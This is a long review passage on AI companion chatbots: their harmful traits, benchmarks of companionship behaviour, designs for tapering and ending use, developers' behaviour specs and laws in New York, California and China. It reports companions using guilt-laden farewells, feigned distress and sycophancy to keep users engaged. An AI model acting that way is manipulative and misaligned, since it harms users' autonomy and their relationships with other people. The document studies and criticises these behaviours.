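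*Harmful Traits* analyses this trait and three others in detail: a companion's vulnerability to being discontinued, its high attachment anxiety and its tendency to make users protective. It discusses 14 others more briefly. It links each trait to possible causes and harms. The causes include commercial incentives, short design cycles, training data that contains the trait, and training a model to maximise engagement, as the developers of the Chinese companion XiaoIce did. The harms include reduced autonomy, worse relationships with other people and deception.

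One less obvious cause is giving users whatever they want at that moment. The paper compares this to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Similarly, a companion that talks until 3 a.m. with a user who had meant to get some sleep satisfies one of the user's wishes but goes against another.

The paper counts a companion as harmful if the user ends up worse off than they would have been without it, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is demanding because an app that eases someone's loneliness could still count as harmful if a version without guilt-inducing messages would have helped more. It also suits design decisions, since developers usually choose between versions of a companion rather than between a companion and nothing.

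The paper makes clear that the arrows in its diagram are hypotheses. With this many causes, traits and harms, a critic could draw a plausible line between almost any two. Experiments on farewells have tested one small part of the diagram, whether clinging behaviour leads to longer use, but not whether longer use leads to harm.

### Benchmarks of companionship behaviour

A benchmark is quicker to repeat than an audit by hand because it gives many models the same test. Kaffee and colleagues gave their 368 INTIMA prompts to four models in mid-2025, and another model, Qwen-3, rated the replies. All four reinforced companionship more often than they kept boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 reinforced it most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between.

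The models differed most on sensitive subjects. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person and to direct users to human relationships when prompts concerned love or friendship. But Claude and Gemma maintained boundaries less than the other models when prompts concerned grief, loneliness or other vulnerabilities. Kaffee and colleagues find it especially worrying that boundaries weakened when users were most vulnerable.

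Part of that pattern may come from the scoring, which can count a follow-up question as an attempt to keep the user and reassurance as excessive agreement. A good friend would offer both to someone grieving. Replies that presented the chatbot as better than other people, a clearer danger sign, were the rarest kind of reinforcement. The test looked at single replies, so it would have missed a model gradually encouraging a bond. *CoMPASS*, a benchmark from November 2026, measures how models reinforce parasocial behaviour over several turns.

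*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that year's most direct results on warmth, from tests of 28 AI agents in Chinese and English. Each agent held 20-turn conversations with a simulated user, a model trained on real people's messages. The simulated user confided more when the agent showed real understanding and withdrew when the agent lectured, judged or rushed. Three other models then scored the agent on ten abilities.

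In one example, a woman says she is getting married next year and is terrified. One agent calls her "sweetheart", says the feeling is normal and predicts that the couple will be happy. It sounds the warmest, but she stops confiding in it. She opens up to another agent that recognises her fear of losing control over her own life.

Liu and colleagues found that the agents' main failing was offering surface warmth instead of real support. Many were poor at helping users manage emotions and at challenging them tactfully. Agents built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they are often the ones people use as companions.

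However, a high score doesn't show that an agent is safe to rely on. Agents score higher when they get the user to confide more deeply, and users might find an agent that listens very well very hard to give up. None of the benchmark's 17 kinds of scenario involves a user who wants to leave or cut down, so its results can't be used to update the farewell audit's figures.

*Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (Zhou, Guan and Zhang, 2026) measures something closer to clinginess. The researchers gave 32 language models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure attachment anxiety and avoidance in adults, then examined how selected models behaved in longer conversations about friendship and romance. The conversations are essential because a model can give secure answers on the questionnaire and still repeatedly ask a user for reassurance. The researchers also tested whether instructions could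 change these tendencies, which would matter to a developer who wanted a less anxious companion.

### Is warmth itself the problem?

O'Driscoll and Dechant argue in *Processed Empathy* (2026) that the problem begins with simulated empathy, before a chatbot tries to make its user feel guilty. In their view, caring requires the vulnerability of a living thing, so a chatbot, which can't die, can't care and misleads its user when it says it does. They also fear that a companion that makes no demands will leave people less willing to put up with demands from others.

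The position paper's first argument is philosophical and proves too little to support its conclusion. Even if a chatbot can't care, a kind reply may still comfort someone who knows this, as a blanket comforts a toddler. The second argument is a prediction about behaviour, and the paper offers no new data for it.

De Freitas, by contrast, would keep constant availability, validation and empathic replies, which he thinks support secure attachment. He would remove feigned distress at parting, appeals to guilt and pretend attempts to restrain the user, along with abrupt updates and unreliable responses to crises. The case against the parting tactics is strong because they delayed people's departure without making the conversation more enjoyable, so users would lose very little without them.

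A companion chatbot can be a concern even if it doesn't try to stop users from leaving. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed went to her companion more often, and wanted to come back, because it reliably told her that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. The extra separation distress in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial is another reason for concern, though their warm chatbots were also more sycophantic.

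Some goodbyes are hard to classify even with the transcript. One companion told a student to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that night. Chen and Hiniker count this as coaxing, though a parent might say the same to a child leaving for school. Another told a woman that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, "But until then, you always have me." It is unclear from the wording alone whether that helped her go out or gave her a reason to stay in.

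An experiment could separate the effects of warmth from those of the penalty for leaving by varying both. Some people would have a warm companion and others a businesslike one, with half of each group getting a plain goodbye and half a needy one. After several months, the researchers would compare how easily people could take a week off from the companion and how much they saw of their friends. If the warm companion with the plain goodbye did no harm, De Freitas's remedy would be enough. If its users still struggled to take the week off or saw less of their friends, developers would have to change the conversation as well as the goodbye.

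## Designs for taking breaks, tapering and ending

A chatbot that answers "goodnight" with "goodnight" makes it easier to leave for the evening. Some users also want help taking a week off, cutting down or ending the relationship. *"Death" of a Chatbot*, published in February 2026 by three researchers at the MIT Media Lab, studies how people react when they lose a companion chatbot and proposes designs for better endings.

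### How users make sense of an ending

The researchers collected about 308,000 posts from five Reddit communities, including those for Character.AI and Replika, and used a language model to pick out 86,551 that might discuss an ending. They then read about 800 of these in six rounds, stopping when new posts no longer changed their categories. The paper's introduction gives the number of posts about endings as over 80,000, which is probably too high. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 500 posts and found 50 about endings, which would mean roughly 31,000 in the whole collection.

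Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software that ran it. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one wrote. Someone who thinks this way can blame a company for an update and still believe the companion is intact behind it.

Reactions seemed to depend more on how people understood the technical change than on the change itself. People who called the companion "she" or "my partner" wrote about heartbreak, while those who used "it" mostly complained about poor service.

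Users who thought they could reverse the loss kept trying to do so, while those who thought it was permanent were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over. One user repeatedly fed saved conversations into new chats, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction.

The paper calls the perceived source of a change its *locus*. Users who blamed the company looked for ways around its restrictions. Users who thought the companion itself had changed, or had broken up with them, rarely tried to undo the change, apparently because they felt they should respect the companion's choice.

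Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure most easily. One set strict rules, including no "one last message" and no replacement character, and found that not going through the ending alone mattered most. Another had realised through a companion that they were transgender. They came out and began transitioning, and they left the companion because they didn't want to spend their new life "hiding in a digital space".

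This finding matters most for design, but the posts can't show that choosing the ending caused the closure. People may choose to leave because they already feel ready or have someone else to turn to. Posts about chosen endings were also less common, and someone who deleted an app and reinstalled it a week later may never have written about it. Choosing to leave could still hurt. A married parent who uninstalled an app because a role-played life was taking over their thoughts wrote that they felt empty and broken.

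### Four principles and their example designs

The paper draws four design principles from these findings and illustrates them with mock-up screens. The companion in the mock-ups is a cloud, because people expect clouds to form and disperse.

*Closure* means making it clear that the relationship has ended. It draws on the idea of ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone. In one mock-up, after a socially anxious user has contacted a friend, the app invites them to consider finishing. In another, the cloud proposes an ending and says that what the user practised will leave with them. A farewell ceremony and a review of the user's achievements follow.

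*Restoration* draws on a model of grief in which people cope best by moving back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with life. The screens list skills the user has practised and times they used them with other people. The app also says goodbye to any role-play characters and invites the user to "explore a new story".

*Practice* means treating role-play as rehearsal. If a student is nervous about approaching someone at lunch, the app offers to act out the conversation. A label and an exit button stay on screen throughout. Afterwards, the companion asks what was difficult and how the student might use what they learned.

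*Relatedness* means directing the user towards people. The app suggests contacting a friend the user hasn't spoken to for a while, and lets the user write the message immediately.

The researchers haven't tested any of these designs on users and offer them for discussion. Some could backfire. A user who finds that contacting a friend leads to talk of ending might stop mentioning friends. A cloud that proposes to part could make the user feel abandoned by a partner, and Reddit users who believed their companion had left them were often distressed. The user could also become attached to the "new story" in turn. It would be safer to let the user bring up ending first.

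### Character.AI's phase-out for under-18s

Character.AI carried out a large-scale taper in late 2025. On 29 October it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day and then lower the limit. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at roughly two million, about 10% of 20 million users. They could still make images and reread old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Australia's eSafety Commissioner also gives 25 November as the date open-ended chat ended for minors.

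The same daily limit cut some teenagers' use far more than others'. One Reddit user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study had spent 89 hours on the app in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. A two-hour daily limit would have immediately cut that teenager's use by 84%. Someone who chatted for 20 minutes after school would have noticed no change until the limit fell below 20 minutes or the chats stopped altogether. A limit based on each person's earlier use, such as three quarters of it in the first week and half in the second, would have reduced both teenagers' use gradually.

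The evidence on the results is mostly anecdotal. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that several users described the ban as "absolute hell", but it found few posts about safety measures aimed at minors. Angry posts can't show how many teenagers slept more, saw more of their friends or moved to another app. They also can't show whether the falling limit made the cut-off easier, which Character.AI could have tested by starting the taper a few weeks earlier for some randomly chosen teenagers.

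The company also had to work out who was under 18. According to EMARKETER, it initially judged age by the type of character a user chose to chat with, which must have misclassified some people. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes a lawyer for affected families who praised the company for taking responsibility, but it also covers doubts about the policy.

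Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The filing may make other companies less willing to give up young users, as Character.AI did, though it doesn't show that this decision caused the company's troubles, since Character.AI also faced lawsuits from families.

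### Session limits and break prompts

A session limit ends the conversation after a set time. It lets a user decide in advance when to stop, which is easier than deciding at 1 a.m. in the middle of a good conversation. The best evidence on restricting use comes from Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but it blocked the main AI sites completely instead of limiting sessions.

Short sessions don't seem to prevent a bond from forming, since Kirk and colleagues' participants grew sadder at parting despite chatting for only minutes a day. Users can also easily evade a time limit on one app by opening another. A time limit could cut someone off during a crisis, but if the app made an exception for crises, some users would learn to describe an ordinary bad evening as one.

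A break prompt suggests stopping but lets the user carry on. It can help someone who has lost track of time, and some laws now require such reminders. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the prompt's wording matters, but their participants had already said they were leaving, while a break prompt usually reaches people who want to continue. Many users will probably learn to dismiss it unread, as they do with cookie notices. The prompt should perhaps come from the app rather than the companion, because a companion that suggests a break might sound bored.

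### Memory controls, saved copies and advance notice

User-controlled memory lets people see, correct or delete what a companion knows about them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends it for teenagers, along with technical and emotional support for leaving. In principle, people could also use it to make a companion gradually less personal. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the best test available, memory made no difference to how much people liked the chatbot, so there is little reason to expect that deleting memories would weaken the bond. But deleting a year of shared history could feel very different from never having had it.

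Many people would never use the controls, just as many never customise their chatbot. Deleting a memory could also feel like injuring the companion, and a user might delete the conversation where they decided to cut down.

Memory controls also affect privacy when a company changes hands. The attorneys general of 39 American states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions on user data for the sale of Character.AI. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft contract contained none of them. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the buyer, which the company says is committed to its privacy standards. If a court approves the sale, adults' characters and chat histories will transfer, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. Teenagers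 who reread their old chats may therefore lose them when the sale closes, which the company expects around 31 December.

Data export would let users leave an app without losing the record of something that mattered to them. The best evidence on export comes from earlier shutdowns, after which many Soulmate users saved their companion's personality and rebuilt it elsewhere. This shows that people want copies, but not that having one helps them recover. A copy can also keep someone trying to revive a companion, like the Reddit user who watched theirs "die again". Companies could offer a readable transcript for people who want a keepsake and a fuller file for those who want to move the character.

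Advance notice gives people time to say goodbye, save what they want and tell a friend what is happening. The closures described earlier, which are the nearest thing to a test, suggest that notice helps with practical matters but doesn't prevent grief. *"Death" of a Chatbot* also proposes a "sunset mode", in which the companion acknowledges a coming change, and running old and new models side by side for a time. A sunset mode would have to avoid making users feel responsible for the companion's fate, or it would repeat the guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas would remove.

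Notice is less useful when the company can't say what will happen. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users on 12 October that the platform would either find a buyer or close. It explained how to export data or delete an account and linked to sources of support, which was better than the warning Moxie's owners got. But users waited seven weeks to learn that a buyer planned to keep the platform running. Until then, they couldn't tell whether to say goodbye, and not knowing whether the end is final seems to keep people trying to rescue a companion.

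### Prompts towards people and rehearsal

A companion can encourage contact with people by asking who else knows about a problem, or by suggesting that the user ring a sister they have mentioned. The best test may be the six-week study of a wellness companion that De Freitas cites. Students in it felt more connected to their university, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were seeing more people. Another companion, Lexa, encouraged P11 to talk to others, which is promising but only one case.

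In Li and Dunn's trial, texting a fellow student eased loneliness, but chatting with Sam, a supportive chatbot, did not. A supportive manner may therefore not be enough, and an app might achieve more by introducing willing users to one another than by telling them that friends are important.

Prompts can also drive people away. In CompanionBench, the simulated user confided less when an agent lectured. Someone who has just described a bereavement may hear "Have you talked to a friend?" as "Stop talking to me". The suggestion is worse for someone with no friends. A companion would do better to listen first, then suggest someone the user has already mentioned.

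Rehearsal has the best direct evidence of these tools. In Dunn and colleagues' experiment, preparing with AI made people more likely to have a difficult conversation, which is the outcome a designer would most want to know about. But the experiment doesn't show that AI works better than practising with a friend or making notes, and it didn't involve a long-term companion. Someone attached to a companion might find the practice pleasant enough to put off the real conversation.

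Another risk is that the chatbot is too agreeable as a practice partner. A man who rehearses asking his brother for an apology may get one from the chatbot on the first try and be unprepared when his brother laughs. The chatbot should sometimes disagree, and it should end the rehearsal by asking when the user plans to speak to the other person.

### A six-week taper chosen by the user

Suppose Owen talks to a companion called Iris for 90 minutes every evening. He likes Iris but has stopped ringing his sister and wants to cut down. He can pause or abandon the plan at any time.

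| Week | What Owen does | Minutes a week | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talks as usual, but checks his chat history and notes when and why he opened the app | 630 | Some evidence: people can describe their own use inaccurately |
| 2 | Talks for 60 minutes a day, and never after 11 p.m. | 420 | Conjecture |
| 3 | Talks for 40 minutes a day, rehearses a call to his sister and then rings her | 280 | Experimental evidence for the rehearsal; conjecture for the cut |
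| 4 | Talks for 40 minutes on five days and texts a former colleague every day | 200 | Experimental evidence for the texting, from students; conjecture for the cut |
| 5 | Talks for 30 minutes on four days, makes Iris less effusive and turns off messages it sends first | 120 | Experimental evidence that warmth increases sadness at parting; conjecture that reducing it now will help |
| 6 | Talks for 30 minutes on two days, then decides whether to stop; if so, he says goodbye and saves a transcript | 60 | Reddit evidence for choosing the ending; conjecture for the goodbye and the transcript |

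The daily minutes and the six-week length are all guesses. Owen starts seeing more of other people before he makes the deepest cuts, so that he has someone else to turn to on a bad day. If he sleeps worse or becomes more isolated, he should stay at the same level for another week. If he has thoughts of suicide, he needs help from a person straight away, regardless of the schedule.

The least certain part of the plan is whether Owen should taper at all. Doctors taper some drugs because the body has adapted to them and stopping suddenly can be dangerous, but a chatbot has no such physical effect. The case for tapering is closer to Winnicott's idea of gradual disillusionment, in which a person needs time to find other ways of coping. Yet the participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment stopped using AI all at once and became less lonely, so the better experimental evidence favors a sudden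 break. But few of them depended on ChatGPT for comfort as Owen depends on Iris, and he might find a sudden break much harder.

A taper could make leaving harder for some people, because every permitted conversation is a chance to start again. The Reddit user who banned "one last message" evidently thought so. Researchers could recruit attached users who already want to cut down and randomly assign them to taper, stop at once or wait. They would need to follow participants for several months and count their conversations with other chatbots as well as their visits and calls to people.

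### The case against tapering

An adult who enjoys an hour with a companion chatbot, sleeps well and sees friends may have no problem to solve. If the app keeps steering them towards ending the relationship, it treats a preference as a symptom. *"Death" of a Chatbot* acknowledges this risk of paternalism and leaves open whether its designs respect people who prefer relationships with AI.

The objection is strong against a companion that assumes everyone should eventually leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* warns that relationships without a natural endpoint can trap people, but a companion can offer users a way out without requiring them to take it. The objection is much weaker against a taper the user requested. Many teenagers who wrote on Reddit about overreliance on Character.AI were frustrated that they couldn't stop, and giving them a tool for stopping would respect what they said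 they wanted.

A taper imposed on someone with no other support is harder to defend. Some of the Reddit users in the MIT study described a companion as the only place where they could safely talk about their gender, sexuality or mental health. A teenager with hostile parents can't simply have those conversations at home. Some student Replika users credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts. They may have been right, which is a reason to be careful about taking it away.

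In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) objects to blanket bans because they cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Character.AI's phase-out did treat a 17-year-old who wrote stories for fun the same as one who stayed up all night talking to a chatbot. But parental controls could make things worse for a teenager who confides in a chatbot because of problems with their parents, and targeted safeguards work only if the company can tell which users are in trouble.

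A company can reduce the risk by making sure the user has other support, such as a counsellor, a youth group or a regular call from a volunteer, before it takes a companion away. A housebound widow may never get a replacement. If her companion cheers her up and she still answers the phone when her son rings, it would be hard to justify cutting her use to 30 minutes twice a week.

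## Rules for chatbot behaviour set by developers and governments

How a chatbot treats a user may depend on which company trained the model behind it and on where the user lives. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, and use those documents in training. New York, California and China have adopted laws or regulations on companion chatbots.

### OpenAI's rules on companionship

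In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the section "Respect real-world ties" acknowledges that some users see the assistant as a companion, but forbids any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. The assistant also may not initiate flirting or push for greater emotional closeness. OpenAI gave the section its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build apps on its models can override it. For example, a company could give the model a name and a personality, but couldn't instruct it to turn a user against her friends.

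OpenAI gives examples of approved and forbidden replies. When a user admits to romantic feelings for the assistant, the approved reply treats closeness as natural and says the feelings are fine if they don't harm the user's relationships or make the user withdraw from the rest of life. The forbidden reply claims a special connection and promises to see the user "like they never could". When a user feels lonely, the assistant may offer to talk, but may not say that it wishes it could hold them or that talking to them makes it happy. OpenAI therefore allows users to become attached, but forbids the model to claim the same feelings or use the attachment to isolate them.

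Jang (2025), who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, describes the company's aim as "warmth without selfhood" in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. Jang doubts that science can currently settle whether a model is conscious, but thinks researchers can study how conscious it seems to people. Warmth may be hard to separate from the impression of a self. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, the steering vector that made a chatbot warmer also made it seem more conscious, though that vector was trained to produce both friendliness and claims of lived experience.

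OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, so the 2025 examples show the company's approach but may not match the current wording. The new version is based on five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but regretted that OpenAI had cut passages on kindness and loving humanity.

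Mowshowitz quotes a new passage in the guidance that is relevant to users who want to cut down. Under this guidance, the model should consider what a user might want after thinking more carefully, and can raise the point, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made. If Owen planned to stop talking to Iris by 11 p.m. but asks at 11.30 to carry on, Iris could mention his plan and then accept his answer.

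The new version also covers memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not turn a single request into a lasting preference unless the user wants that. For example, if a user asks a chatbot to call her "darling" on one bad night, it shouldn't assume she wants that every night. The model must also not claim to have deleted or forgotten something when it doesn't know, which matters to anyone who erases a companion's memories when leaving it. OpenAI warns that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

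### Anthropic's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

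People can sensibly apply this test to their own lives, but it is hard for a chatbot to apply from a conversation. Qiao's patient M would probably have endorsed his use of ChatGPT while Qiao was on holiday. N, who used AI to confirm that Qiao was failing him, might have endorsed his own use just as firmly. An agreeable chatbot can also help persuade someone that their reliance on it is wise.

Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic's rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even when it is playing another character. The rule covers only sincere questions, so a user who is writing a detective story with Claude can still ask the detective whether he is human and get an answer in character. OpenAI's 2025 rule against lying was a default that app developers could explicitly override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a bot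 named Fred deflects a question about which model it runs on, though that is a smaller deception than claiming to be a person.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI, which relies on rules of action, with Anthropic, which emphasises character and virtue. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a chatbot flirted first, but would find it much harder to check whether the chatbot showed good judgement about a user's long-term interests. Good judgement may be more useful in cases nobody foresaw, such as a user who wants help writing a eulogy for a companion on another app.

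Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that Anthropic frames an AI system as something close to a person, including by writing about its "wellbeing". They would tie the constitution's ethical terms to human rights law. Their objection matters for companion chatbots because a user who believes a chatbot has needs may feel guilty about leaving it. Anthropic could reply that it would be dishonest to claim certainty that Claude has no inner life. A chatbot can avoid both problems by acknowledging the uncertainty without asking the user to look after it.

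Neither document binds a companion app built on someone else's model. The app's maker can choose an openly available model such as Llama, which Kirk and colleagues adjusted to be warmer or colder. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they approve characters, make money from engagement and test for harm. Their answers would be more informative about companion apps than a general promise to put users first.

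### How developers measure emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would test all future models for emotional reliance as part of its standard safety checks. The company was mainly concerned with exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to encourage offline contact with people and professional help when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support.

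OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model from August 2025 with an update released on 3 October. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In OpenAI's automated grading of deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the new model behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the old one.

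That is a large improvement in the replies, but OpenAI did not test whether users came to rely on ChatGPT less. A user could be reminded of friends at every suitable moment and still talk only to the chatbot. OpenAI also wrote the definition, chose the conversations and graded the results. It could have learned more by giving the update to a random half of willing users first. A month later, it could have asked both halves how much they saw other people and how hard they would find a week without ChatGPT.

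OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, sent messages showing possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). This figure does not measure emotional dependence, because someone can write affectionately to a chatbot without giving up other parts of their life.

Such a rare pattern is also difficult to count. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are strongly attached, and a detector correctly flags 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, that adds 999 people. The company would then report a rate of about 0.18% instead of the true 0.1%, and more than half of the people flagged would not be strongly attached. If the company used the same detector to decide whose conversations to interrupt, it would interrupt most of those people by mistake.

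An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, which the company can train and test separately. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector raised both together, but better training might still separate them. To support its claim, OpenAI would need to show that users found a new version warmer while its sycophancy scores stayed the same.

Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* focuses on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Less sycophancy may make Claude a better confidant, but a frank chatbot can still replace other people in a user's life, so Anthropic's evaluations can't be compared with OpenAI's reliance scores. The INTIMA benchmark allows a direct comparison, but only of models from mid-2025.

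OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a commitment to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent on the service without benefit to them. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, a warmer chatbot was more engaging but no better for people's well-being. To keep this commitment, a company that found the same with its own chatbot would have to give up the more engaging version, or at least find some other benefit to justify it.

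### What New York and California require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about their feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services.

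California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled into thinking it was human. Operators must always disclose this to users they know are minors. By default, they must also remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must take reasonable measures to avoid showing minors sexually explicit images, and must publish their procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

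The California law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so it could apply to a talking toy that remembers a child from one day to the next. The law's required reminders that the chatbot is artificially generated would work better on a tablet than in a toy bear. A four-year-old may not understand what the reminder means, and might learn more from a parent.

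Neither law regulates how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye. As introduced, SB 243 would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A companion app could therefore give every required notice on time and still hint at a secret whenever the user tried to leave, unless another consumer protection law prohibited this.

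### China's measures on human-like AI

China's regulators have gone much further in addressing how users feel about a chatbot. Five agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Chen (2026) confirms in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* that the measures took effect on 15 July, and lists national security, citizens' rights and the healthy development of the industry among their aims.

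The final rules require platforms to detect emotional distress, intervene in crises, limit excessive use and give users full control of their personal data (Xinhua, 2026). They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance, education and research. Products are easier to classify this way than conversations, because people also confide in assistants meant for work.

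An earlier draft of China's rules gives more detail on what the regulators intended, though companies have to follow the final text. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a duty to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy, and to intervene in cases of "extreme emotions or addiction". Emotional companionship services could not make it hard for users to leave, and had to stop as soon as they asked. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* adds that two hours of continuous use would trigger a prompt to take a break, and that companies would have to handle shutdowns responsibly. The draft also required guardians' consent before minors could use emotional companionship services.

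The table compares the main duties. The New York and California entries describe the laws as they first took effect, and details marked "draft" come from the earlier version of the Chinese rules.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | All users, with repeats every three hours | Users who might be misled, and all known minors | Users in general (draft) |
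| Long sessions | Only the repeated notice | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Limits on excessive use; break prompt after two hours (draft) |
| Risk of suicide | Detection and referral to crisis services | A published procedure, including referral | Detection of distress and intervention in crises |
| Leaving a conversation | No specific duty | No specific duty | No obstacles, and an immediate stop on request (draft) |
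| Enforcement | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Existing system of algorithm filing and audits (draft) |

The most visible early effect of the Chinese rules was the closure of companions on Doubao and Qwen. A company may find it cheaper and safer to drop a service than to judge which of its users are too dependent. Rules meant to protect people from unhealthy bonds can thus cause sudden separations, even for people whose bonds were harmless. Requiring companies to give existing users reasonable notice would reduce this side effect.

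### Repeated reminders that the chatbot is not human

Repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human could plausibly weaken users' reliance on it, if the impression of a person helps to create that reliance. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that warm, humanlike design and simulated empathy lead people to treat chatbots as social partners, and that developers reinforce this by training models on replies that people perceive as warm and empathic. They recommend treating conversational AI primarily as a tool that supports human relationships.

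Some evidence supports this argument. Warmer design makes a chatbot seem more conscious, and some people believed the chatbot Jessie was human when researchers told them it was, so an honest notice at the start is clearly worthwhile. But these experiments didn't test whether reminding people who already know they're talking to a chatbot makes them less attached.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot does much to protect them. Their opinion paper appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says "It would be a mistake to assume" that mandatory reminders will greatly reduce risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Jang also observes that people who are sure AI isn't conscious can still form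 deep attachments to it.

Research on users supports this part of their case. For example, the Soulmate users who mourned their companions already knew the companions were not real, so they had no false belief for a reminder to correct.

There is less evidence for the claim that reminders cause harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. According to The Independent, these users might be upset both by whatever led them to the chatbot and by the reminder that they are separate from the thing they are confiding in. This could well happen, but the size of the effect is unknown. People who knew that Jessie was a chatbot still became less lonely after talking to it, which suggests that a chatbot can comfort people who know what it is. However, they knew this before they began, so the result doesn't show how a reminder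 would affect someone in the middle of a painful confession.

The timing of reminders that a chatbot is not a person could matter. In a hypothetical case, Ruth is telling her companion chatbot, Wren, at 1 a.m. that her mother has died when a banner appears, saying that Wren is not a person. Ruth already knew that, and the interruption may feel like a rebuke. If she asks a week later whether Wren misses her mother too, an honest answer would be useful then because she has raised the question herself.

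People can become attached to a companion chatbot through short daily sessions, but they won't see reminders that appear only after hours of continuous use. Someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every night would get New York's notice at the start of each evening, but never the repeat at three hours or the two-hour prompt in China's draft rules.

Laestadius told WUWM that periodic reminders could harm users' mental health, but neither Laestadius nor Campos-Castillo wants to abandon them. According to MSUToday (2026), they want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. Laestadius also wants to know when companies should send or pause them. Some people may need reminders more than others. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and a person who has come to believe that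 a chatbot is a trapped human being may never think to ask whether it is an AI. A standard notice might help that person, or it might become part of the delusion.

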